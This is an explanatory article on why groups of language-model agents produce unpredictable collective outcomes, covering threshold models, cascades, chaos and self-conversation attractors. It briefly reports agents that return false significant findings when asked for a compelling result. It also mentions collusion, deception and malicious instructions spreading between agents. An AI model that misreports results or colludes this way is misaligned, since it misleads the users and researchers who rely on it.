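# How language-model agents that imitate text and pursue local goals produce unpredictable group behaviour

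## What a language-model agent does at each step, and what counts as a collective outcome

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to choose actions in pursuit of a goal. It might run code, send an email or post on a forum. According to *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026), the first coding agents, which read files and write and run programs, appeared around 2023 and came into wide use in early 2025. The paper cites an estimate that spending on AI coding applications had reached an annual rate of $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025.

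Many agents now work alongside other agents, reading one another's messages and editing the same files. The group can arrive at a result that no member chose, such as a shared convention, a price level, or a committee's decision. Such a result, which describes the group as a whole, is a collective outcome. It can surprise even people who know each agent well. The reasons start with what happens inside one agent in one step.

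### How a language model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Unbelievable", for instance, might consist of "un", "believ" and "able". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) defines a language model as a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Given "The capital of France is", the function assigns "Paris" one of the highest probabilities. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page of prose.

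A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model first gives each token i a score sᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in play and at T = 1 their probabilities are 60% and 40%. At T = 0.5 they become 69% and 31%, and at T = 2 they become 55% and 45%. At T = 0 the software skips the draw and always takes the top token.

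In ordinary use, a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, the setting that should make its output repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed.

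The answers varied because the number of other people using the server varied. A server handles requests in batches, and the number of users affects the batch size, which affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. Computers round the results of their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Usually the last digits make no difference, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can determine which one the model picks. Thinking Machines then ran the test with software that keeps the order of the additions the same, and all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the model took 42 seconds with the better version of this software and 26 seconds without it.

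People can remove this randomness if they control the server and accept the drawbacks. Most users don't control the server, and some can't set the temperature either. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, for example, that model silently ignores any temperature a user sends.

The text that goes into the function is the model's context. It includes the user's instructions, any documents, the model's own output so far and whatever other agents have written. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this joins the context too. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that a model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay the same during use, so the model carries no memory from one conversation to the next. All its information about the present situation is in the context. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*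 gives a context size of 1 million tokens, enough for several long novels.

### From a model to an agent

A model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in a second program, the harness. Liu calls "Agent = model + harness" the most popular definition. The harness puts a goal and a description of the available tools into the context. When the model produces text in a set format that names a tool, such as a web search for a certain phrase, the harness runs the tool and adds the results to the context. The model then continues from the longer text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as looping through reasoning, acting and observing without needing a person to guide each round.

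Since the model itself remembers nothing, the harness also has to supply a memory, usually by saving notes and putting some of them back into the context later. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) writes the whole arrangement as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first equation, the model π chooses the action aₜ based on the latest input xₜ, the current goal gₜ and whatever the retrieval step R pulls from the memory Mₜ. In the second, the update step U rewrites the memory using the action, the environment's feedback oₜ and any reward rₜ. Because the agent's actions change its memory and its memory affects later actions, a single bad entry can mislead the agent for many steps.

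When there are several agents, *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) adds two steps to the loop. In one, called broadcasting, an agent sends its output to others. In the other, the pattern of who communicates with whom can change. One agent's output then becomes part of another agent's context, as a direct message, a shared file, or a post on a forum such as Moltbook, where the members are AI agents. In each case the receiving agent gets tokens, and a false contact list looks much like a true one unless the agent can check it and does.

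### Local optimisation

Local optimisation means choosing the step that best serves an agent's own immediate goal, without regard to its effect on the whole group. The agent need not be selfish. A polite, helpful agent that does exactly what its user wants is optimising locally if nothing in its context or training leads it to account for its effect on the rest of the system.

An agent's local goal can come from the instruction in its prompt. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) varies this instruction, prompting models to write strategies with either a "Selfish" or a "Collective" attitude. The strategies are for social dilemmas, which are games where the move that is best for each player individually leaves the group worse off. The paper also mentions a real case with the same structure. Automated crawlers were competing to download AI training data from small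 code-hosting websites, and their combined traffic knocked some of the sites offline, so none of the crawlers could download anything more from them.

An instruction can have this effect without mentioning competition. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, compared with about 5% for an analysis fixed in advance. Each agent worked alone and gave its user roughly what the prompt requested. If thousands of researchers make the same request, journals fill up with false findings, a problem that was not in any agent's context.

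An agent's goals also come from training. In reinforcement learning, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, an agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to get more reward. They call this method the basis of modern reasoning models. For a coding agent, the reward might depend on whether the program passes its tests. If the program also breaks something that another team's agent relies on, the reward stays the same unless somebody included that in the score.

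### Two kinds of imitation

Language models learn by predicting the next token in enormous quantities of text, much of it by people. They learn to imitate how people write in a given setting, so a model with a forum thread in its context tends to write like someone on a forum. Every copy of a model has the same habits from the same training, which Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) describe as a shared baseline in *Conversable Complexity*. The opinions of a thousand agents running on one model are therefore far from independent.

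In-context imitation is copying or continuing a pattern in the model's current context, such as another agent's phrase, format or choice. People often use this deliberately by putting a few worked examples in a prompt for the model to follow. Among agents it happens even when nobody intends it, because each agent's output enters the next agent's context, where it looks much like an example.

Learned imitation affects even an agent that has never encountered another agent, whereas in-context imitation requires something to copy. Experimenters can therefore hide the other agents' output and check whether the behaviour persists. If it does, it came from training or from the instructions, and if it disappears, exposure to the other agents at least partly caused it. This test does not fully separate the two kinds of imitation, since a model may follow a crowd in its context partly because its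 training text contains many examples of people following crowds.

### An illustration in three messages

The following exchange is invented. An office manager has one agent that writes notices for the staff kitchen and another that checks them for safety problems. The left-hand tap drips, and a plumber is coming on Thursday.

The first agent sends a draft notice asking staff to use the right-hand tap until Thursday. The second agent replies that a dripping tap can leave water on the floor, which is a slip hazard, and that the notice should address this. The first agent then rewrites the notice to say that the kitchen is closed until Thursday because of a slip hazard. The second agent has no safety objection to this version, so the notice goes up.

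The manager wanted people to use the other tap. Neither agent had been told to close anything, and each reply makes sense as a response to the message before it. The second message is local optimisation, because the checking agent's whole job was to look for risks, and it had no reason to weigh them against the disruption to people's lunch. The third message contains both kinds of imitation. The agent copied the phrase "slip hazard" from the context, while the closure came from training, since hazard notices very often announce closures. A strong model might well avoid this mistake, but the exchange doesn't depend on any agent malfunctioning, which makes the general problem hard to test for.

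### Two meanings of "unpredictable"

Suppose the manager runs the kitchen exchange ten times, and the kitchen closes in four runs and stays open in six because the checking agent happened to write "looks fine" in some of them. This is run-to-run variation, in which the same or nearly the same starting point leads to different collective outcomes. Now suppose the kitchen closes all ten times. The result is repeatable, but there is still an individual-to-group gap, because the manager would not have guessed the result from testing each agent alone, where one wrote clear notices and the other spotted real hazards.

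Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, measured both in one experiment. They had agents choose four songs from a list of 48, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. The songs were new, so no agent could know them from training. For each of 13 models, they ran one "independent" world of 1,440 agents that could not see each other's choices, and 16 "influence" worlds of 720 agents each. Agents in the influence worlds acted one after another and could see how many recommendations each song already had. In eight of those worlds, the list also put the most recommended songs first.

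The researchers measured variation by comparing each song's share of all recommendations across every pair of the eight worlds that had the same rules. For all 13 models, the shares differed more between influence worlds than between two random halves of the independent world's agents, where the difference was close to zero. Chance also affected the independent agents, through the token draws and the shuffled order of the titles, but it averaged out over hundreds of agents. Randomness in single agents is thus not enough to make a group unpredictable. In the influence worlds, an early recommendation changed the context of every later agent, so the effects of chance could build up. When the list put popular songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the independent world did, for every model.

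To measure the gap, the researchers calculated how far the shares in each influence world were from the independent ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The shares differed clearly for all 13 models. Testing the agents one at a time would have given a good estimate of which songs they liked but would not have reliably predicted which songs would win. Both effects tended to be weaker in models that scored higher on general benchmarks. The 13 models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but none of the leading models of late 2026, in which the effects may be smaller.

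How well a test of a single agent predicts group behaviour depends on what the test measured. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked a small model whether it would share a post, given how many of its contacts had already done so. It almost never shared when 2 of 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, the same fraction, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. A forecast of the group's behaviour based only on the fraction would therefore be wrong, but one that also used the number of contacts could be accurate.

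Testers often do not know in advance which details matter. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents that each pass their own safety tests can still fail together, and recommends running the whole system in a sandbox for many rounds. One such test may be enough to expose a gap, but testers need to run it several times from the same starting point to find variation between runs.

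## Theory: how simple local rules produce surprising group results

Sociologists and economists were studying how group behaviour differs from individual behaviour decades before language models existed. Their models reduce each person to one rule for responding to others, so researchers can see exactly where a surprising result comes from. But the results depend on the models' assumptions, and agents that exchange text fit some of those assumptions better than others.

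### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) examines choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where the benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others join. A person's threshold is the number of people, or the share of the group, that must join before that person does. Someone with threshold 0 will riot alone, while someone with threshold 99 will wait until 99 others have joined.

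In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the window still breaks, but nobody else joins. The replacement raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

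To handle any crowd, let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or lower, and let r(t) be the share rioting at time t. Then

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the original crowd, the number of people willing to riot is always one more than the number already rioting. The replacement closes that gap at one rioter.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was below about 12.2, the riot stopped at around six people or fewer. Just above 12.2, nearly all 100 joined. Two crowds with the same average threshold and almost the same spread can therefore behave very differently. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from people's average interest in an action to how much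 that interest varies.

The model assumes that thresholds stay fixed while the riot grows, that everyone can see how many have joined, and that each person switches only once as the crowd grows. Granovetter's counterexample to the last assumption is a diner who avoids both empty and packed restaurants. A group of such people may never settle. Chance plays no part in the basic model, so the same crowd produces the same riot every time, and any surprise comes from how individual thresholds combine into a group result.

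### Predicting a crowd from its average

Granovetter's equation assumes that each person responds to how many people in the crowd have acted, and it ignores who influences whom. This is an example of mean-field theory, which predicts the behaviour of a large group by replacing individual interactions with their average effect. To apply it to agents, researchers need to measure their response function, which is the probability that an agent makes a choice given what it is told about the choices of others. If an agent picks option A with probability f(x) when a fraction x of the group last picked A, then the fraction of a large group that picks A next will be close to f(x).

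Take an invented response function with a mild pull towards the majority:

f(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

If 45% of the group picks A, each agent picks A in the next round with a probability of 40%. The share then falls to 31%, 17%, 4% and almost nothing. Starting from 55%, it climbs to nearly 100% in the same way. Unanimity for A and unanimity against it are both attractors, states the system moves towards from many starting points. Someone who tested one agent and saw a shift from 45% to 40% would hardly expect the group to become unanimous. The result from 45% is still predictable, at least in a large group. From exactly 50%, chance decides which side wins, so the result varies between runs with the same agents.

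Averages can mislead when groups are small. Granovetter imagined a city where exactly 1% of people have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. Everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly. But 37% of random crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0%, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1% to join them. About half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter.

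Social ties also affect the outcome. In simulations where friends had more influence than strangers, the crowd in which everyone would otherwise riot most often ended with a single rioter. The crowd with the replacement varied much less, rarely going beyond five to ten rioters. The average response is therefore more useful to know for some groups than for others, and one cannot tell from the average alone which kind a group is.

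### Information cascades

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how sound reasoning can lead people to copy others even when they gain nothing by conforming.

Suppose farmers are deciding, one after another, whether to plant a new seed that is equally likely to be good or bad. The seed is worth planting if it is probably good. Each farmer has run a small private trial that gives the right answer 75% of the time. They can see what earlier farmers decided but not their trial results.

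Ann goes first and follows her trial. She plants, so Bob knows her trial went well. If his went well too, he plants. If it went badly, the evidence is balanced and he flips a coin. Bob plants. Carol goes next, and her trial went badly. Ann's decision is as informative as a good trial, so it cancels out Carol's bad one. Bob's decision is weaker evidence, because he may have flipped a coin, but it still favours the seed. Carol works out a 58% chance that the seed is good, so she plants.

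Carol would also have planted if her trial had gone well, so Dave can't infer her result from her decision. He is in the same position as Carol and plants regardless of his own trial result, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade. A cascade can also start with two rejections, and then nobody plants a seed that may be excellent.

If each private signal is right with probability p, the chance that a long line of people ends up in the correct cascade is

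p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

If each farmer's trial has a 75% chance of being right (p = 75%), a line of a million farmers who see one another's decisions but not the trial results has an 81% chance of settling on the right answer. That is little better than one farmer with one trial, whereas a hundred farmers who pooled their results would almost certainly get it right. Even when trials are barely better than guessing, the chance that no cascade has started after ten farmers is below 0.1%.

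A cascade is easy to break, however, because it rests on the evidence of only the first few people, no matter how many have followed them. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a single public signal can make people use their own evidence again, even when that signal is slightly less reliable than a private one. For 1,000 people with 75% accurate signals, an average of ten public signals along the way raised the chance of ending in a correct cascade from 81% to 98%.

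The result holds only if people decide one after another and see earlier actions but not the evidence behind them. If they could see the evidence, enough contrary results would eventually change the group's behaviour. Agents that post their findings along with their decisions might therefore avoid this problem. The agents choosing songs in the experiment by Hashemi and colleagues saw only how many recommendations each song had, so their situation was much closer to the farmers'.

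Agents can herd even if none of them reasoned like Carol. A language model may repeat a popular choice because it has learned to continue patterns, regardless of what the choice implies about the evidence. New evidence may do little to correct a herd that forms this way, though it should sway agents that are weighing evidence.

### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

Groups can also reach extreme results without anyone copying a belief or joining a crowd. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs did this on Amazon, using rules far simpler than a language model. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Michael Eisen describes how a biologist in his laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

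Eisen watched the prices and worked out the rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Over one full round, each price was therefore multiplied by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The price grew by about 26.8% a day, enough to double roughly every three days. When bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57, profnath's rule gave about $3,530,663, and bordeebook's next price was about $4,486,022.

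Both rules make commercial sense. The seller profnath probably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Because profnath undercut by 0.17%, any markup above about 0.17% would have sent the prices upwards, and neither program had a price ceiling.

The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, apparently because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's soon followed, dropping to $134.97. Growing at 26.8% a day, the price would take about 51 days to climb from $134.97 back to the peak.

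This loop involved no randomness, and once Eisen knew the multipliers he could predict prices to five significant digits. It was hard to know beforehand that the two rules would respond to each other. Testing either program against ordinary prices set by people would have revealed nothing wrong.

### Sensitive dependence and chaos

Some systems are hard to predict even for people who know all the rules. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe sensitive dependence on initial conditions as the possibility that small changes in a starting state grow over time and lead to significantly different behaviour. The divergence rate λ, also known as the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast this happens on average. If two runs start a tiny distance d₀ apart, their distance after time t is roughly

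d(t) ≈ d₀ exp(λt)

The gap grows exponentially when λ is positive and shrinks when λ is negative. For the Amazon prices, λ was the natural logarithm of 1.2684, or about 0.24 per day. Those prices were not chaotic, because they only went up, and a starting price 1% higher would have stayed 1% higher.

In a chaotic system, the gap between the two runs grows even though the system stays within limits, so they end up in unrelated places. Under a common working definition, a bounded system is chaotic if λ is positive. Stricter definitions also require that the system can get from any part of its range to any other.

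*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that programs bidding for online advertising slots can behave chaotically. An advertiser asks such a program to win as much value as possible without paying more than the slots are worth. The program multiplies its value for each slot by a number m and bids the result. After each round, it raises m if it paid less than the value it won and lowers m if it paid more. The calculation does not include other bidders' interests.

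The simplest chaotic case has one bidder facing many slots whose minimum prices are evenly spread. The bidder's surplus is m − m²/2. If it adjusts m by three times the surplus, the rule is

new m = m + 3(m − m²/2)

After ten rounds of this rule, a starting value of m = 1.067 becomes about 0.79, while 1.069 becomes about 2.66. (The exact starting values are 16/15 and 1.0693 recurring.) The gap grows about 700-fold, which gives an average λ of 0.66 per round, close to this rule's long-run value of 0.69. If the adjustment were less than two times the surplus, m would settle at 2.

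Another case has two bidders and two slots. Each bidder wins the slot it prefers and pays a price set by the other's bid, so each one's target changes when the other adjusts its bid. Small adjustments lead to a stable price, larger ones make the bids alternate between two levels, and still larger ones produce chaos. Even so, total value and average revenue approached the same figures in the chaotic simulation as in the stable one. Bids can therefore be unpredictable without making the market unpredictable, although both figures did get worse in the auction with one bidder.

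The chaos in these examples depends on large adjustments, and in the two-bidder case it disappears if bidders never bid less than a slot is worth. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore also studied bidders that adjust continuously. They proved that auctions can be designed to reproduce, to any desired accuracy, any system in a broad class that includes Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for its chaos. In a simulation of one such auction, they estimated λ at about 0.142 per unit of time. At that rate, a small error grows a millionfold in about 97 units, and measuring the starting point ten times more accurately would extend a forecast by only about 16 units. Since the auction was built to imitate the circuit, we can't infer from this result how often real advertising markets are chaotic.

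Stein and Raidl point out that λ describes the growth of infinitely small differences averaged over infinite time, but a real difference may grow faster or slower over a short period. This caution applies to measurements of λ in committees of language models, where the smallest edit to a message is one token and the discussion may last only a few rounds.

### Risk factors for groups of AI agents

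*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applies much of this theory to AI. It distinguishes three ways a group can fail. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, conflict is when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion is when agents cooperate where they should compete, as when sellers keep prices high. The paper also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The right-hand column below adds how each factor relates to imitation and local goals.

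| Risk factor | What it means | Link to imitation or local goals |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to miscoordination, deception or conflict | Local goals: an agent may gain by withholding information |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections greatly change the group | Imitation: agents pass on errors they have read, and copies of one model share the same faults |
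| Selection pressures | Training, or the choice of which agents to use, favours bad behaviour | Both: models absorb human biases from text, and competition can reward aggression |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapting to one another create feedback loops and unpredictability | Mainly local goals, as with the Amazon prices |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, so they miss mutual gains | Local goals: each agent may do better by breaking its word |
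| Emergent agency | Harmless systems together acquire new goals or abilities | No direct link: the combination matters most |
| Multi-agent security | Groups create new openings for attackers | Partly imitation: agents can repeat malicious instructions to one another |

In an experiment on network effects, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour. After each rewrite, the same model answered ten factual questions about the original article. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite started from the previous one, so a lost fact had little chance of coming back. Some of this loss may be harmless, since a humorous version can leave out a detail without getting it wrong. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model now.

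They also warn that agents running on the same few models may all react to a signal in the same way at the same time. In Granovetter's riot example, people have different thresholds for joining, so each person who joins can prompt someone slightly less bold to follow. A thousand copies of one agent could have nearly the same threshold, so the group might ignore a trend for a long time and then follow it all at once.

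Hammond and colleagues' main example of destabilising dynamics is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. People had little time to step in, unlike the Amazon sellers, who had weeks. Hammond and colleagues knew of no examples of chaos in the leading AI systems of early 2025.

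### What the theory leaves to measurement

All these models start with a rule for how individuals respond to others, and none can supply that rule for a language model. Granovetter saw the same difficulty with people, whose thresholds are hard to measure before they act. He reports a test by David Dozier, who used data from 18 Korean villages to estimate women's thresholds for adopting family planning and then predicted adoption in five others. The model predicted far better than standard methods when the estimates explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less than half. Some of the data behind the estimates could only have been collected after the events, so even the good predictions deserve caution.

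Agents are easier to measure than people in one respect, because a researcher can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times and change only what it is told about the others. Deciding what to vary is difficult. In Baumann and Starnini's test, the number of others mattered as well as the fraction, and the wording of the report, the order of the options and the reasons other agents give might matter too. An agent might also follow a majority up to a point and then turn against it, like Granovetter's diner, or give much more weight to one confident message than to ten plain votes.

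Finally, the threshold model applies only if each person's rule stays the same while the group changes. An agent's context grows with every message it reads, so a response function measured in the first round of a discussion may be wrong by the tenth.

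## Conversation experiments: what happens when models read and answer one another

Researchers can study how a growing context affects a model by letting two copies of it talk to each other without a task. The copies have little to optimise locally, so any pattern that appears comes mostly from imitation.

### Two copies of Claude

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 4 described an experiment in which researchers connected two instances of the model and gave them open prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the discussion soon turned to consciousness and the nature of the instances' own existence. Long exchanges of thanks followed. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic called this end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor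 and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training.

Word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns show that the drift was consistent. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The details varied much more. Only a sixth of the conversations contained the spiral emoji, but one of them contained 2,725 spirals, about nine-tenths of the total. The drift is mainly an individual-to-group gap, because it happened nearly every time but a tester who had only seen Claude answer people's questions would hardly have expected it.

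The ending also depended on whether the instances could stop at any time. When the researchers let them, the conversations lasted about seven turns. They still covered consciousness and gratitude but ended before the spiritual part.

Newer Claude models drift towards subjects other than consciousness. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic test with 200 conversations per model, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (35%). For Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (50%), and for Opus 4.6 it was "performativity" (46%), roughly the question of whether one's words are sincere or a performance. A forecast based on one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

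### Where other models end up

Some models from other companies also reach the spiritual bliss seen in Claude Opus 4. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models each hold five conversations with copies of themselves. Every conversation opened with "Hello!" and ran for 60 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the seven, then read each transcript and assigned it to one of six phases, the last two of which counted as spiritual bliss.

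Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, reached those phases within the first 30 messages and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. Knowing which company made a model therefore does little to predict where its conversations end.

Conversations can get stuck without reaching bliss. In one sample, two copies of Grok followed an invented lawsuit about a flood, and message after message began "Let's stay inside the flood docket and watch". The judging model put this conversation in phase 1, "initialization", because the scale had no phase for legal drama. Grok and GPT-4.1 nano conversations also varied the most from run to run, while the other models' conversations mostly resembled one another.

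*models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes another way these conversations can end. After 30 turns of talking to each other, two copies of GPT-5.2 had set themselves a job and were drafting policy documents and correcting each other's tables. They had produced no philosophy.

The conversations also changed how models behaved afterwards. Lopez-Sola and colleagues left the finished conversation in the context and then sent harmful requests, such as questions about dangerous chemicals. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek gave safe responses considerably more often than they had without the conversation. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek's responses safer, so the spiritual content may have contributed little to the effect. Whatever the cause, tests on a fresh model would have underestimated how safely these models responded after a long conversation.

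### Debates between different models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) picked 20 controversial topics and told one agent to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Each debate lasted 20 turns. Seven models debated copies of themselves and one another.

The researchers converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers (here 384) that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then subtracted the average for each topic, which left mostly differences in style. Debates between copies of the same model started in roughly the same region and moved apart, each towards an area typical of its model. The same happened when the agents had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

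These areas overlap more than the paper's separation score suggests. The score is the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own final messages. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as separation. But the distance includes the spread of both models' messages, so the score can never fall below 1, and two models with the same range of final messages would score about 2. Four of the eight models they scored were below 2, including Claude Opus 4.5 in shorter conversations.

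The models' habits differed more clearly. Another model rated every message from 0 to 1 on several traits. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, and the next-highest model averaged 0.12. Nvidia's Nemotron averaged 0.84 for agreement, while Grok 4.1 averaged 0.12.

When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated its own copy. The pairs ranged from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which ended 68% closer, to Grok and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart. Often one model influenced the other more than it was influenced itself. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while Gemini Flash moved 54%. GPT-4.1 nano moved the furthest, at 67%, but it had only one partner.

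Models also moved sideways, towards neither model's usual endpoint, by about 80% of the distance between the two endpoints. Someone who knew exactly how each model talks to itself could therefore partly predict the mixed debate, but not by averaging the two.

### A model that paraphrases itself

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, studied a simpler loop with only one model. The model paraphrased a sentence written by a person, then paraphrased its own paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. In each round it produced ten candidates, and the software kept the most probable one.

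The wording began to alternate instead of moving further from the original each time. For example, one sentence in round 7 described the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, as a "safeguard" that stopped 51 senators from "dominating" the minority. In round 8 those words became "protection" and "overpowering", and in round 9 they changed back.

Wang and colleagues measured the alternation with

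τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

where Tᵢ is the text after round i and d is the share of characters that one would have to change to turn one text into the other. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. An ordinary paraphrase differs from its source by about 0.68, which would correspond to a score of 0.32. GPT-4o scored 0.81, and Llama 3 70B, which had one of the weaker cycles, scored 0.60.

The cycle has two steps because paraphrasing is reversible. The model must change the text but keep its meaning. If B is the most likely rewording of A, then A is usually a very good rewording of B, so the model returns to A. Other reversible tasks produced the same pattern, including translating a text back and forth, which scored 0.87.

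The researchers then tried to break the cycle:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Pick one of four prompts at random each round | Cycle remained |
| Alternate between four different models | Cycle remained |
| Raise the temperature | Texts varied more but still alternated, then became nonsense |
| Ask for more varied grammar | Score fell from 0.80 to 0.67 |
| Replace 5% of the text with synonyms each round | Score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 |
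| Swap words in 5% of the text each round | Score fell from 0.77 to 0.62 |
| Show the model the previous version as well | Cycle grew to three steps |
| Keep a random candidate instead of the most probable | Cycle weakened |

So part of the effect came from the software keeping the most probable candidate. The rest persisted after a change of model, which suggests that the four models tend to favour similar wording.

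### How a small lean could become a large one

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that the spiritual conversations come from Claude's slight tendency to talk about consciousness and bliss. The tendency is too weak to notice in a single answer, but it grows when each message builds on the last. Alexander compares this to an image generator that keeps redrawing its own picture until a slight preference becomes a caricature.

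Small changes from one message to the next could plausibly compound into a large drift. If each message were 5% more effusive than the one before, the difference between neighbouring messages would be hard to notice, but the 60th would be about 18 times as effusive as the first. The 5% is an invented figure, and compounding doesn't explain why the conversations drift towards stillness and Sanskrit rather than, for example, increasingly excited talk about football.

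The explanation has several parts, some better supported than others. The first is that models tend to reply agreeably. When one copy makes a mildly philosophical remark, the other praises it and adds to it instead of objecting or changing the subject. Ko and Geiping note that researchers generally trace this habit to training on human ratings, since people tend to rate agreement highly. Comparisons between models fit this explanation. Grok 4.1 agreed least in the debates, and Grok 4.3 mostly stayed out of the spiritual phases. But this part is still conjecture, because the models also differ in many other ways. A proper test would change one model's agreeableness and nothing else.

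Next, each copy picks up the other's tone. Ko and Geiping tested this by changing the partner while keeping the model and topics the same. Models commented on the conversation more when they debated Claude Haiku, which often does this itself, and used more flattery when they debated Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5. This in-context imitation has the best experimental support of any part of the explanation.

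The growing context probably then strengthens the pattern, because each effusive message is another example to continue, but this has not been well tested. The paraphrasing experiment shows that a loop can form without a growing context, since the model normally saw only the latest version. When it also saw the previous version, the cycle became longer but did not end. Researchers could test the effect of context in conversations by deleting the older messages halfway through and checking whether the drift slows.

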